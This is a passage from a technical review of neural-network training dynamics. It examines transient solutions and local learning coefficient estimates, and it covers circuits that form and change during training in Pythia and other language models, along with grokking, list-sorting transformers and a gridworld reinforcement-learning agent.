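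A more basic objection comes from the random-feature networks of Turnbull and Simon. Their loss is a quadratic function of the trained weights, with a single basin, so there are no two minima with different LLCs to compare. Yet the network still generalises and then memorises. The generalising phase is just a stretch of the path towards the bottom where the slope is small but not zero.

A Bayesian version of such a model shows what might be saved. Suppose the loss is a sum of terms (h/2)(w − w\*)², one for each direction in the space of weights, where h is the curvature and w\* the best value. With a bell-curve prior of variance 1 centred on zero, the posterior average after n samples is a fraction nh/(1 + nh) of w\*. Adding these fractions over all directions gives an effective dimension, which counts how many directions the data have pinned down so far. With two directions, the values are:

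| Samples (n) | Learned, h = 1 | Learned, h = 0.0001 | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 50% | 1.50 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 99% | 1.99 |

If the steep direction generalises and the shallow one memorises, this posterior shows transience too. Complexity grows with n even though the model has only one minimum.

Training time also behaves like sample size here. If gradient descent starts from zero, it has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−ht) of each component after time t, where h is the curvature and t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For the shallow direction, this is 1 per cent at t = 100 and 63 per cent at t = 10,000. These figures don't match the table exactly, but in both cases a direction becomes important once its curvature multiplied by n or t reaches about 1. This is the clearest justification for treating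 training time as sample size, though it covers only models with a quadratic loss.

An effective dimension therefore preserves the idea that complexity grows during learning, but not the explanation based on LLCs. The LLC at the single minimum is 1 throughout, one half for each direction. For the shallow direction, Watanabe's expansion gives a penalty of (1/2) log n, or 2.3 at n = 100, whereas the exact penalty, (1/2) log(1 + nh), is only 0.005. The difference lies in the lower-order terms that Carroll and colleagues assume will cancel. In this model, those terms cause the transience by keeping the memorising component out of the early solution.

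The rescued version is also hard to tell apart from the piece-by-piece account. In both, the network learns steep directions before shallow ones, the shallow ones harm performance on new tasks, and the network need not switch between solutions. Transformers may still have rival minima, since they train all their layers and can build separate circuits. But transience alone is not evidence for such minima, because it also occurs without them.

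### What an LLC estimate measures

In practice, an LLC estimate is closer to an effective dimension than to the quantity in Watanabe's theorem. A direction counts fully only if its curvature is large enough to keep the sampler's noise from moving the weights far. Carroll and colleagues ran 4,000 sampling steps, each with noise of variance 0.00005, which moves a weight by about 0.45 in a flat direction. The term meant to keep samples near the starting point would have allowed about 10, so the number of steps limits the movement. The exact LLC would count directions of curvature 1 and 0.01 equally, but with these settings the first contributes almost its full one half to the estimate and the second contributes about a twentieth of that.

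Carroll and colleagues tuned these settings on a small sample of runs and checkpoints. The Geweke diagnostic, a standard convergence test, still indicated that most sampling chains were far from converged. They disregarded this result because the test is sensitive to very small trends and the drift was small at most checkpoints. That is reasonable for comparing networks, but one would also expect a slow drift if the sampler were still spreading into shallow directions.

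Lakkapragada compared estimates with known values in simple models. For a linear network with a narrow middle layer, the estimates rose with the layer's width as expected, though the fitted coefficients were about 13 per cent too small. For polynomials, they were clearly below the theoretical value of half the number of coefficients. Lakkapragada suggests that limiting the inputs to a short interval makes different polynomials equivalent, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval. A likelier reason is that high powers of x are close to zero over most of it, so changing their coefficients hardly affects the loss, and the sampler treats those directions as free.

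Away from a minimum, the sampler can also find weights with lower loss than the starting point. Suppose the loss slopes downwards by 0.01 per unit along one weight. With Carroll and colleagues' settings, this slope alone would lower the estimate by 9 if the sampler ran until it settled, but only by about 0.01 after 4,000 steps. The result again depends on how long the sampler runs, and a transformer in the middle of training has many such slopes. Chen and colleagues obtained negative estimates at some very degenerate points, although a true LLC can't be negative. Adjusting the step size corrected them, but nobody can choose the right step size for each point before knowing where training will go. The estimates still ranked the solutions correctly.

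One reply is to stop treating these numbers as estimates of the exact LLC. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, define a separate, local Bayesian model around each checkpoint, using a Gaussian prior centred on the current weights. Averages over this model are well defined even if the checkpoint is not a minimum, and researchers can test whether they are useful.

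Hitchcock and colleagues did so with a transformer that learned patterns of filled and empty sites on a grid, in which filled sites always connected the bottom to the top. From the local Bayesian models at checkpoints during training, they inferred that sparser patterns would make this connection easier to learn. When they retrained the network with more of these patterns, it learned the connection faster. Local Bayesian measurements can therefore help predict how gradient descent will respond to different data. However, they measured how strongly the loss responds to a change in the data, not the LLC, and no comparable experiment has used LLC estimates to predict when a network will leave ridge.

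## Transient circuits in language models

Language models trained on ordinary text also go through temporary stages. Usually an error disappears, or one attention head stops contributing to a skill that the model keeps. In the small experiments, by contrast, the network lost an entire method of solving its task.

Most of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published 154 checkpoints from each training run of 143,000 steps.

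### A period of favouring the wrong name

Dahiya and Blondin measured the early preference for a repeated name by counting how often Pythia models gave "Mary", the correct answer, a higher probability than "John" after prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The models began near 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing, then fell well below it and later recovered to nearly perfect scores. In the model with 160 million parameters, accuracy was lowest at step 2,000, at 32 per cent, while loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.96 at step 3,000. Nine more training runs of the same size, with different random seeds, starting weights or data order, all showed the dip in accuracy.

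At its low point, the model gave "John" a probability of about 2.4 per cent and "Mary" 1.2 per cent, and on 99 per cent of the prompts some other word was more likely than both. The temporary behaviour is therefore a bias between two unlikely answers, which a test of the model's top prediction would miss.

To find the heads behind this bias, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output in turn. They kept a head if replacing it made "Mary" more probable and also improved its score against both "John" and a third name that wasn't in the sentence. They ranked these heads on a second set of prompts and then fixed the selection. The final test used different names and sentences, so the way they chose the heads could not inflate its results.

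In that test, they replaced each selected head's output at the last word with its average output on sentences with no repeated name. Using the output from a single other sentence would have been simpler, but might also have brought in a name from it. At the low point of every model tested, the replacement made "Mary" more probable relative to "John".

This shows that the heads were doing harm, but not that they were copying a name. Dahiya and Blondin therefore replaced only the information that the heads read from the first "John" with information from a sentence that had a different name in that position. The heads then raised the probability of that other name, as copying heads should.

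### The suppressing head

Dahiya and Blondin next looked for the head that most favours "Mary" in each finished model, and traced it back through training. In the finished 160-million-parameter model, this head directs 93 per cent of its attention from the last word to the second "John", and its output lowers the probability of "John". That share of attention was less than 1 per cent at step 2,000 but had reached 85 per cent by step 3,000.

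The early head differed from the later one in more than the strength of its output. Multiplying its output by 16 at step 2,000 raised accuracy only from 32 to 36 per cent. But when Dahiya and Blondin replaced its weights with those from the end of training, and left the rest of the early model unchanged, accuracy rose to 69 per cent.

| Model size (parameters) | Lowest accuracy | Copying heads selected | Probability of "Mary" relative to "John" after replacing them | Accuracy with the finished suppressing head |
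|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 32% at step 2,000 | 21 of 144 | 2.2 times higher | 69% |
| 410 million | 29% at step 2,000 | 17 of 384 | 1.3 times higher | 89% |
| 1 billion | 36% at step 1,000 | 22 of 128 | 1.5 times higher | 81% |

At their low points, the two larger models typically gave "John" about 2.0 and 1.7 times the probability of "Mary". Replacing the copying heads removed only part of that bias, so other components must have contributed. The suppressing head doesn't work alone either, since accuracy in the finished models stayed at 78 per cent or more when Dahiya and Blondin replaced its output.

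As the suppressing head develops, it outweighs the copying heads, but this earlier copying mechanism also changes. The copying heads do much less harm later in training, and in the 160-million-parameter model they eventually contribute to the correct answer.

It is less clear why copying comes first. Dahiya and Blondin reproduced the dip with a toy task in which the network reads three symbols. In at least 90 per cent of the examples the answer is the last symbol, but if the last symbol repeats the first, the answer is the middle one. All ten networks they trained did worse than chance on the exceptions before learning them. A rule that works on most of the data can therefore cause temporary errors on rare cases, but Pythia's dip may have a different cause.

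Two GPT-2 models and the separate OLMo family of language models showed related reversals. But two small models that Dahiya and Blondin trained on ordinary web text developed the bias without a strong recovery, so the stage that suppresses it doesn't always occur within a training run.

### A stable skill that moves between heads

A mechanism can also change while the behaviour stays much the same. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia models choose "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". They followed the 1-billion-parameter model and ten training runs of the 410-million-parameter model. A model scored only if it chose the right verb for both sentences in a pair.

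All the models learned this within about 2,000 steps. Median accuracy in the ten smaller models was 96.9 per cent at that point and 91.7 per cent at the end of training. But none of the 11 models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end.

To measure each head's importance, Yao and colleagues replaced its output with an average and checked how much the preference for the correct verb weakened. They also swapped its output between the singular and plural sentences and checked whether the preferred verb changed. In the 1-billion model, two heads in the last layer accounted for most of the effect at first. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important, and it remained so.

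The neurons that feed into these heads changed less. All 21 of the neurons at the subject noun that mattered most at step 18,000 were already important at step 8,000, and 18 were still important at the end of training. Many of them switched from acting through one of the early heads to acting through the later one. The set of important neurons also tended to shrink during training, though not steadily. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early, spread-out circuit serves as a scaffold for the later one, but they didn't test this by preventing the early circuit from forming.

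### Induction heads that lose or change their function

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found similar turnover among induction heads in one training run each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu compared the heads that met the test for induction when such heads first appeared with those that met it at the end of training. Only about a third of the heads that met the test at either time did so at both. In OLMo 1B, the set changed only because new heads joined it, but in the other two models some of the strongest early heads dropped out.

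The later behavior of these heads varied. In Pythia, three became attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text. Early in training, switching off these three heads lowered the model's accuracy at copying random tokens by 10.2 percentage points. At the end of training, switching them off did not lower accuracy. This is removal in the strict sense, because the heads no longer contributed to the task.

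In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads instead began attending to earlier occurrences of the current token. Finding the earlier occurrence is one step in induction, so these heads could still be useful. By the end of training, one of them no longer had the attention pattern of an induction head, but switching it off still lowered copying accuracy by 3.1 points. Researchers who looked only at attention patterns would have wrongly counted it as removed.

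Some induction heads acquire a broader function. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt demonstrates. Suppose a prompt lists ten words, each with its opposite, and then an eleventh word. Yin and Steinhardt average a head's output over many such prompts and insert the average into a prompt whose answers they have shuffled. If this makes the correct opposite more probable, the head carries information about the task.

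Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and lost much of their copying pattern as the new function developed. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction makes the more complex function easier to learn, but the order of events alone can't establish that.

This change also doesn't mean that in-context learning was fading, because a head that stops copying may become more useful for learning from examples. In the models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the main function-vector heads hurt in-context learning about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt it much more.

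### Neurons that detect German

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues had earlier found both decline and reuse among individual neurons. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023), they searched the 70-million-parameter Pythia model for neurons whose activity distinguishes German from English text. They found 229 that did this well at some point in training. Most became good detectors around the tenth checkpoint and had lost the ability by the fifteenth.

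The disappearance of these detectors had little effect on the model's predictions. Fixing any one of them at its average activity on English text usually did not noticeably change the loss, even on German text. The model may also have continued to recognise German through combinations of neurons, which a test of single neurons would not detect.

One detector lasted and became more important. Holding its activation fixed raised the loss on German text by 0.4 per cent at checkpoint 20 and by more than 10 per cent at checkpoint 100. Neurons in later layers had come to depend on it to complete common three-token German sequences. The model could predict these sequences almost as well before it used the detector for them, so it is unclear why the connection formed. Quirke and colleagues suggest that it stops the later-layer neurons from responding to text in other languages.

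The cases differ in what happened to the mechanism and in whether anyone could have seen the change in the model's behaviour:

| What happened | Example | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Outweighing, with some later reuse | Name-copying heads in Pythia (Dahiya and Blondin) | The bias towards the repeated name ends |
| A different head does the work | Agreement heads in Pythia (Yao and colleagues) | Agreement remains accurate |
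| Removal | Three early induction heads in Pythia 1B (Xu) | Other heads continue copying |
| Removal | Most German-detecting neurons in Pythia 70M (Quirke and colleagues) | Little effect on predictions |
| Reuse | Induction heads that become function-vector heads (Yin and Steinhardt) | The new function supports learning from examples |
| Reuse | The lasting German detector (Quirke and colleagues) | Little improvement on the sequences that depend on it |

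This reuse is similar to that in the two-layer character network, whose second layer was first used for in-context learning and later for the hybrid strategy. But that network stopped following its context, and none of the cases in the table involves a comparable loss.

### Whether in-context learning fades at scale

None of these studies shows general in-context learning fading during large-scale pretraining, the long first stage of training on ordinary text. Some evidence points the other way. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when Pythia models learn to repeat a sequence, complete a pattern or choose the correct name. They used five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each. In their checks, once a model's top prediction became correct, it stayed correct. This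 is compatible with the dip in the naming task, since at the low point neither name was usually the top prediction.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides training into stages using changes in the local learning coefficient (LLC). A language model with about 3 million parameters first learned which tokens tend to follow one another, then common longer sequences. It then formed heads that attend to the previous token, followed by induction heads. This is evidence that structures form in a sequence, but not that the earlier ones dissolve. After its in-context learning stage, a small regression transformer in the same study became more specialised to the kind of data it was trained on.

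Xu's results contain one hint that copying accuracy declined. Early in training, switching off a few heads lowered it by more than 10 points, so it must have been above 10 per cent. By the end of training, accuracy was only about 4 to 5 per cent. Xu nevertheless describes the capability as stable. The test used sequences of random tokens, which are unlike ordinary text, so models could get worse at it without getting worse at learning from normal examples.

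The choice of test also matters because one measure of in-context learning could decline while another held steady. Some researchers measure how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Others give the model a few worked examples and score its next answer. Yin and Steinhardt found that in most of their larger models, induction heads mattered more for the first measure, while function-vector heads mattered more for the second.

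Language models' resemblance to human readers can decline during training, even as the models get better at the training task. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) tested how well the probabilities that models give to words predict how long people take to read them. The match improved until about the time specialised attention heads formed, then levelled off or worsened while the loss kept falling. Switching off single heads had mixed effects, but a training penalty that suppressed the formation of such heads reduced the decline.

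The small experiments may also exaggerate how easily in-context learning fades. Their training data repeated the same characters or tasks so often that memorized answers could eventually match or beat answers worked out from the context. A language model is usually trained on most passages only once or a few times, and many of the answers it must predict depend on the context. "John" refers to different people in different stories, so the model can't recall from training who received the drink in a new story.

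Ordinary text contains some fixed associations that recur often, such as countries and their capitals. Under the gate model of Chan and colleagues, a language model would switch to recall for these common facts but still depend on context for rarer items. Such fading could be hard to detect because an average score across many tasks might barely change.

Dahiya and Blondin ran a limited test of repetition by training small models on ordinary text mixed with naming-task sentences from a fixed pool of 4,000. When these sentences made up 5 per cent of the training data, each appeared about 16 times, and the model ended with 90 per cent accuracy on new names. At 30 per cent, each appeared about 96 times, and the model ended with perfect accuracy on familiar names but only 76 per cent on new ones. Heavy repetition may therefore have made the solution depend on familiar names. But the second model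 also saw less ordinary text, and its lower final score doesn't show that its accuracy on new names was ever higher during training.

### What a study of finished models misses

Researchers who examine only a finished model can mistake its current mechanism for the one that first produced the behaviour. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model ends training with a compact agreement circuit. Yao and colleagues reproduced most of the effect of changing the subject from singular to plural by altering 18 neurons and one attention head. Researchers could not tell from that circuit alone that other heads were mainly responsible for agreement at step 2,000.

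The same part of a model can also have opposite effects at different times. Dahiya and Blondin disrupted the 160-million-parameter model's internal state at the second "John". At step 2,000, this raised the probability of "Mary" relative to "John" by a factor of about 2.6, but in the finished model it lowered that ratio by a factor of about 60. A test on the finished model alone would suggest that the information at the second "John" had always helped the model predict "Mary".

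A finished model may also rely on components it did not need in order to learn a task. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model depends heavily on its German detector to complete certain sequences, yet earlier in training it could complete them without the detector. Removing the detector at the end of training therefore shows that the model has come to rely on it, but not that the model needed it to learn the task.

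Checkpoints saved during training solve only part of this problem, because they show which structure formed first but not whether the later one depended on it. To find out, researchers have to prevent the early structure from forming and continue training, as Singh and colleagues did with in-context learning in their character network. The spacing of checkpoints also limits what they can show. After the first 1,000 steps, the official Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and the suppressing head in the 160-million-parameter model went from almost inactive to strongly active between two of them.

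## Whether simple structure is learned before complex structure

The claim that networks learn simple structure before complex structure can mean three things:

- Order: when a network passes through two solutions, the simpler one comes first.
- Retention: a network keeps what it learns early and builds on it.
- Growth: the complexity of what a network has learned only rises during training.

If growth holds, order holds too, because a later solution can't be simpler than an earlier one. But order can hold without growth, since complexity may fall while a network stays with one solution. Order and growth together don't guarantee retention, because a network can satisfy both while discarding a simple solution and learning an unrelated complex one.

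### How transient solutions fit the three claims

Transience is hardest to reconcile with retention, but how much a network discards varies from case to case.

| Transient solution | Simpler than its replacement? | Kept and built on? |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge in regression transformers | Yes, by LLC and by polynomial degree, at intermediate M | Unclear |
| Degree-three component in random-feature networks | Yes, by degree | Yes |
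| 2-Gen in Markov chain networks | Yes, by number of parts | The first attention layer keeps its role |
| In-context learning on labelled characters | Depends on the measure | The second attention layer keeps its role |

Turnbull and Simon's random-feature networks are the clearest case of retention. Like the two-layer linear network, they keep every component and add others, and only the score on new tasks gets worse. The regression transformers may or may not keep their earlier components. Carroll and colleagues compared the transformers' outputs with those of ridge and dMMSE but left the analysis of internal circuits to future work.

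For Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues traced which parts of the network each strategy uses. In 1-Gen, the first attention layer averages over the whole sequence, and the first feed-forward block turns that average into a prediction. The current state barely affects the prediction. 2-Gen also needs the second attention layer, and 2-Mem needs both attention layers and both feed-forward blocks. The number of parts in use therefore grows during training, which supports the idea that simple structure is learned before complex structure.

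These networks give mixed evidence on whether earlier structure is retained. The first attention layer changes its role when a network leaves 1-Gen. When the network later moves from 2-Gen to 2-Mem, the first layer keeps its new role, but the induction head in the second layer disappears.

In Singh and colleagues' character experiments, the second layer survived while the first changed. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reports what looks like a more complete loss in another in-context classification task. At the peak of in-context learning, the transformer's weights roughly matched a hand-built design that classifies by taking a step of gradient descent on the examples in the context. By the end of training, they had changed and no longer seemed to implement that method.

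Model complexity does not keep growing throughout training, even in the setting that best supports the claim that simple structure is learned before complex structure. Carroll and colleagues' estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of model complexity, fell late in training in every network, including those that never moved away from the ridge regression solution.

### Which measure of complexity

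Even in linear regression, the local learning coefficient (LLC) and polynomial degree agree on which predictor is simpler only for some values of M, the number of training tasks. With two tasks, the memorising predictor is simpler than ridge by LLC but more complex by degree, because it still needs high-degree components.

The training runs don't show which measure is right at small M. With four or fewer tasks, the networks of Carroll and colleagues showed no real dip in novel-task error, which fits both the LLC and the other measure. It fits the other measure because so few tasks cannot vary in all eight directions, so a network could learn the degree-three component first and still do badly on new tasks.

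In training on labelled characters, in-context learning appears before the hybrid strategy. In-context learning stores less information but requires more depth, so which of the two is simpler depends on the measure.

A full table that pairs 12,800 characters with 12,800 labels takes about 156,000 bits. The hybrid needs less because it only has to choose between the two labels in the context. If it stored a five-bit code for each character and compared it with the codes of the two labels, the wrong label would have the same code as the right one in 1 of 32 cases. A guess would be correct in half of those, so the network would be right 98.4 per cent of the time. The trained network scored 98.7 per cent. By this rough calculation, about 64,000 bits might be enough, which is still far more than in-context learning seems to need.

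Measured by compressed program length, in-context learning is also simpler than memorisation when there are many items to memorise. However, the classification results of Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that this measure understates the difficulty of copying from the context.

The LLC could help because it would measure the complexity of both the circuit and the stored labels on the same scale, but nobody appears to have estimated it for either strategy. An estimate for in-context learning would also be hard to interpret, because when in-context learning peaks, the network is still improving and already contains part of the hybrid. The character experiments therefore neither support nor contradict the claim that simple structure is learned first.

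LLCs are also difficult to compare across architectures. In a footnote, Lakkapragada describes a regression task with a sinusoidal target, in which a wide ReLU network represented memorisation and a linear model built from sine and cosine waves represented generalisation. The memorising network had the lower LLC, apparently because many different weight settings gave the same outputs. A solution with a low LLC may therefore not be what a person would call a simple rule.

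### Grokking

In grokking, the memorising solution comes first. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied networks that learn to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime p. Each of the K hidden neurons squares its input, so the network's score for answer k is

fₖ(x) = Σⱼ vₖⱼ(wⱼ·x)²

The input x has 2p entries, which mark the two numbers. Each neuron therefore has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones. One of these 3p weights is redundant, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by four leaves the output unchanged. Each neuron can thus change the output in 3p − 1 independent ways, and each of these adds one half to the LLC. If all the neurons do different work and the network is not too wide, the generalising solution has

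LLC = K(3p − 1)/2

For the memorising solution, Cullen and colleagues assume that the first layer stays at its random starting weights and only the pK outgoing weights change. The LLC is then at most pK/2.

In the paper's main experiment, p was 53 and K was 1,024, so the formulas give 80,896 for the generalising solution and at most 27,136 for the memorising one. Taken at face value, these values contradict the paper's main claim that the network moves from a complex memorising solution to a simpler generalising one.

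The two figures are not directly comparable. The memorising formula leaves out the first layer, and the generalising formula overestimates the LLC if some neurons duplicate others or do nothing. Cullen and colleagues allow for such neurons by replacing K with the effective number of neurons. With p = 53, generalising has the lower LLC if it effectively uses fewer than about 344 of the 1,024 neurons, roughly a third. The measured LLC of trained networks grew in proportion to both p and K, as the generalising formula predicts. This confirms how the generalising solution's complexity scales, but doesn't show whether it is lower than that of the memorising solution.

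The claim therefore rests on LLC estimates made during training, which Cullen and colleagues averaged over 100 runs. Training loss fell sharply early on and training accuracy was soon nearly perfect, while accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. The LLC then rose to a peak and declined as accuracy on unseen sums increased rapidly. It kept falling for a while after both accuracies levelled off.

Measured by the LLC, grokking contradicts both the claim that simple structure is learned first and the claim that complexity grows during training. But the result again depends on the measure. Cullen and colleagues also estimated the total curvature of the loss around the current weights, another common measure of how sharply a solution is tuned. It rose and fell with the LLC until the network had generalised, then began to rise again while the LLC kept falling. They suggest that the loss was becoming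 flat along more directions in parameter space but steeper along the rest.

Cullen and colleagues avoid a conflict with singular learning theory by separating which solution is preferred under the theory from when training reaches it. They use the LLC to determine the preferred solution for a fixed dataset, and do not treat training time as sample size. The timing depends on optimisation. Memorising can come first because the output layer quickly fits the training answers using random features, whereas the generalising solution cannot appear until the first layer has learned useful ones. This division is sensible, but it means that the LLC alone no longer predicts the order in which solutions appear. Predicting the order also requires something like the learning speeds in the circuit account.

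Learning might also need high complexity early on to succeed. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) analysed sparse parity in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*. In this task, the target is the product of k out of D inputs, each equal to 1 or −1. If the relevant inputs are already known, a network needs only about k neurons, however large D is. To find those inputs from noisy gradients, it needs a much more varied set of neurons. In one version of their model, this variety multiplied by the number of samples has to be D^(k−1), up to constants and logarithms. With D = 100 and k = 3, that is around 10,000.

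Once the network has found the relevant inputs, it no longer needs the extra variety, so complexity could fall without harming its predictions, but the theorem doesn't show that it will. Complexity here measures the variety of the neurons' responses, which can be high even in an untrained network.

### Sorting networks that become simpler

A network's complexity can also fall while the network is still getting better at its training task. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. To output the next number, a head can attend to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one and copy it.

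For about 100 steps, the loss fell steeply and the LLC rose. Both then levelled off while the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. In the last stage, the heads divided the numbers between them and the loss fell again, but this time the LLC fell too.

Urdshals and Urdshals interpret the division of labour as a simpler solution. The LLC also fell without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, though the division was less clean. In an earlier post on the same networks, *measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers*, they note that the Adam optimiser may still have had some regularising effect.

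Specialisation can't be the whole cause, because the LLC also fell slightly in a network with only one head. The post says there is no conclusive evidence that specialisation lowers the LLC. It also reports that when the training lists contained sorting errors, the LLC did not fall and the heads did not divide the numbers. In a different task, calculating running totals, the LLC rose and levelled off as accuracy reached 100 per cent.

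The post compared the LLC with the combined rank of the matrices that describe the two heads, which counts the independent patterns they contain. Without weight decay, the rank stayed constant while the LLC fell. Without layer normalisation, a step that rescales the network's internal values, the rank dropped steeply at about step 100, but the LLC didn't peak until about step 27,000. Someone using only rank would have concluded that this network became simpler long before it learned to sort.

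The division of labour was itself transient when neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were on average 2.2 apart instead of 4.7. The heads divided the numbers as before, but the range one head covered kept shrinking. That head eventually stopped copying and began to lower the scores of the numbers that the other head copied. The LLC fell as the range shrank, and reached its minimum when the suppressing head began to form. Meanwhile, the network got worse at sorting lists with wider gaps between numbers.

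Carroll and colleagues saw a similar loss of generality in their regression networks, but there the specialised solution had the higher LLC. In the sorting network, the specialised solution appears to be simpler, so a network can become more specialised without becoming more complex.

### An agent whose complexity rises in steps

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) found a much better match with simple-before-complex learning. They extended Watanabe's free energy formula to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Regret, the difference between the best possible expected reward and the agent's own, replaces loss. They used the theory to predict that agents would move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

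They tested this with a simulated mouse that looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was always in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The agents typically went through three phases:

| Policy | Average LLC estimate |
|---|---|
| Move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| Head for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
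| Take a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

These averages come from 25 agents. At each transition, regret dropped quickly and the LLC jumped. Because the grid has only 14,520 possible states, Elliott and colleagues could calculate regret exactly, so sampling noise can't explain those drops. But the LLC values are estimates, and they varied widely in the last two phases, with standard deviations of 47 and 85.

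Here the agent clearly learned simple structure before complex structure, but complexity did not increase throughout training. During the last phase, the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of model complexity, drifted down in every run even though the agent's behaviour hardly changed. The network seems to have developed a simpler way of carrying out the same policy.

It also seems doubtful that the network retains its early policy. If the cheese is below and to the right of the mouse, the final agent does the opposite of what it did at first. Elliott and colleagues argue that a transition can replace the underlying method, contrary to the common assumption that training refines early policies and adds to them. Their evidence is mostly behavioural, though. The second policy already includes a rule for reaching cheese that lies on the way, and the network might have extended that rule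 to the whole grid. They suggest estimating the LLC of individual layers, which could reveal internal changes that don't show up in the policy.

Agents can also skip a simple solution. The discount rate sets how much value a reward loses with each step the mouse takes to reach it. When Elliott and colleagues made this loss smaller, some agents went straight from the first policy to the last. A detour through the corner then reduced the reward's value by less, so there was less pressure to leave the first policy. Simpler solutions come earlier among those that appear, but this ordering doesn't predict which ones will appear.

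### What the theory still rules out

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their tradeoff between loss and complexity doesn't account for grokking, where complexity falls. One reply is that complexity can fall when two solutions have equal loss, because the formula then favours the one with the lower LLC. This explains why the network ends up at the generalising solution, but not why it memorises first, because with equal losses the main terms of the formula favour the generalising solution at every sample size.

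To explain the early stage, the theory has to use the smaller terms, which Carroll and colleagues assumed would cancel in the regression task. Suppose that generalising has an LLC lower by 10, and that the smaller terms favour memorising by a constant 80. The preference switches when 10 log n = 80, at about 3,000 samples. If the constant is 100, it switches at about 22,000 samples. Nobody has measured this constant for these networks, and increasing it by a quarter delays the switch sevenfold, so the theory can hardly predict grokking, although it can describe it afterwards.

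Equal loss is also a strong assumption. Cullen and colleagues used a small penalty on large weights. Two solutions with the same training loss can have different penalties, so the network may have been reducing the total of loss and penalty throughout. The list-sorting networks don't fit the equal-loss case, because their loss fell along with the LLC. The main terms would always have favored the later solution, so they don't explain why the heads overlapped first.

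If the smaller terms can take any constant value, very few orders are impossible. As n grows, the preference can switch from an earlier solution A to a later solution B only if B has a lower loss or a lower LLC than A.

| Loss from A to B | LLC from A to B | Can growing n cause the switch? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Yes | Ridge to dMMSE, gridworld agents |
| Unchanged | Falls | Yes, if the constant favours A | Grokking |
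| Falls | Falls | Yes, if the constant favours A | List sorting |
| Rises | Falls | Yes, but only at small n and if the constant favours A | None here |
| Unchanged or rises | Unchanged or rises | No | None here |

Elliott and colleagues call falling regret with a rising LLC the most typical transition, so other kinds are possible. The theory therefore predicts that simple structure will usually come before complex structure, but doesn't require it. It does rule out a move to a more complex solution that doesn't lower the loss. Such a move would count against the theory if networks made it repeatedly from different random starting points, with no weight penalty or other hidden pressure, and then stayed in the more complex solution.

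One list-sorting network, trained without layer normalisation or weight decay, comes close to this description. Its LLC fell until step 10,000 and then rose slightly until the end of training. The network could already sort perfectly during this rise, but its loss may still have been falling, because loss keeps shrinking as a network becomes more confident in correct answers. A small drop in loss could have offset the small rise in complexity.

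The theory is easier to test if n is the size of a fixed dataset, as in Cullen and colleagues' approach. If the smaller terms cancel, the posterior then favours a more complex solution only when each extra unit of LLC lowers the loss by at least log n / n. Lakkapragada's modular addition networks trained on about 1,124 sums, so the loss would have to fall by about 0.006 per unit if it were measured as minus the log-probability of the correct answer. If it regularly fell by less than this as the LLC rose, training would be moving to solutions that the posterior disfavours, as it already has in some of Chen and colleagues' small autoencoders.

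Researchers could test directly for the excluded move by taking grokking networks that have already generalised, removing any weight penalty, and continuing to train them on the same sums while tracking the loss and the LLC. If the networks went back to memorising with a higher LLC and no lower loss, neither a growing sample size nor the smaller terms could explain the change.
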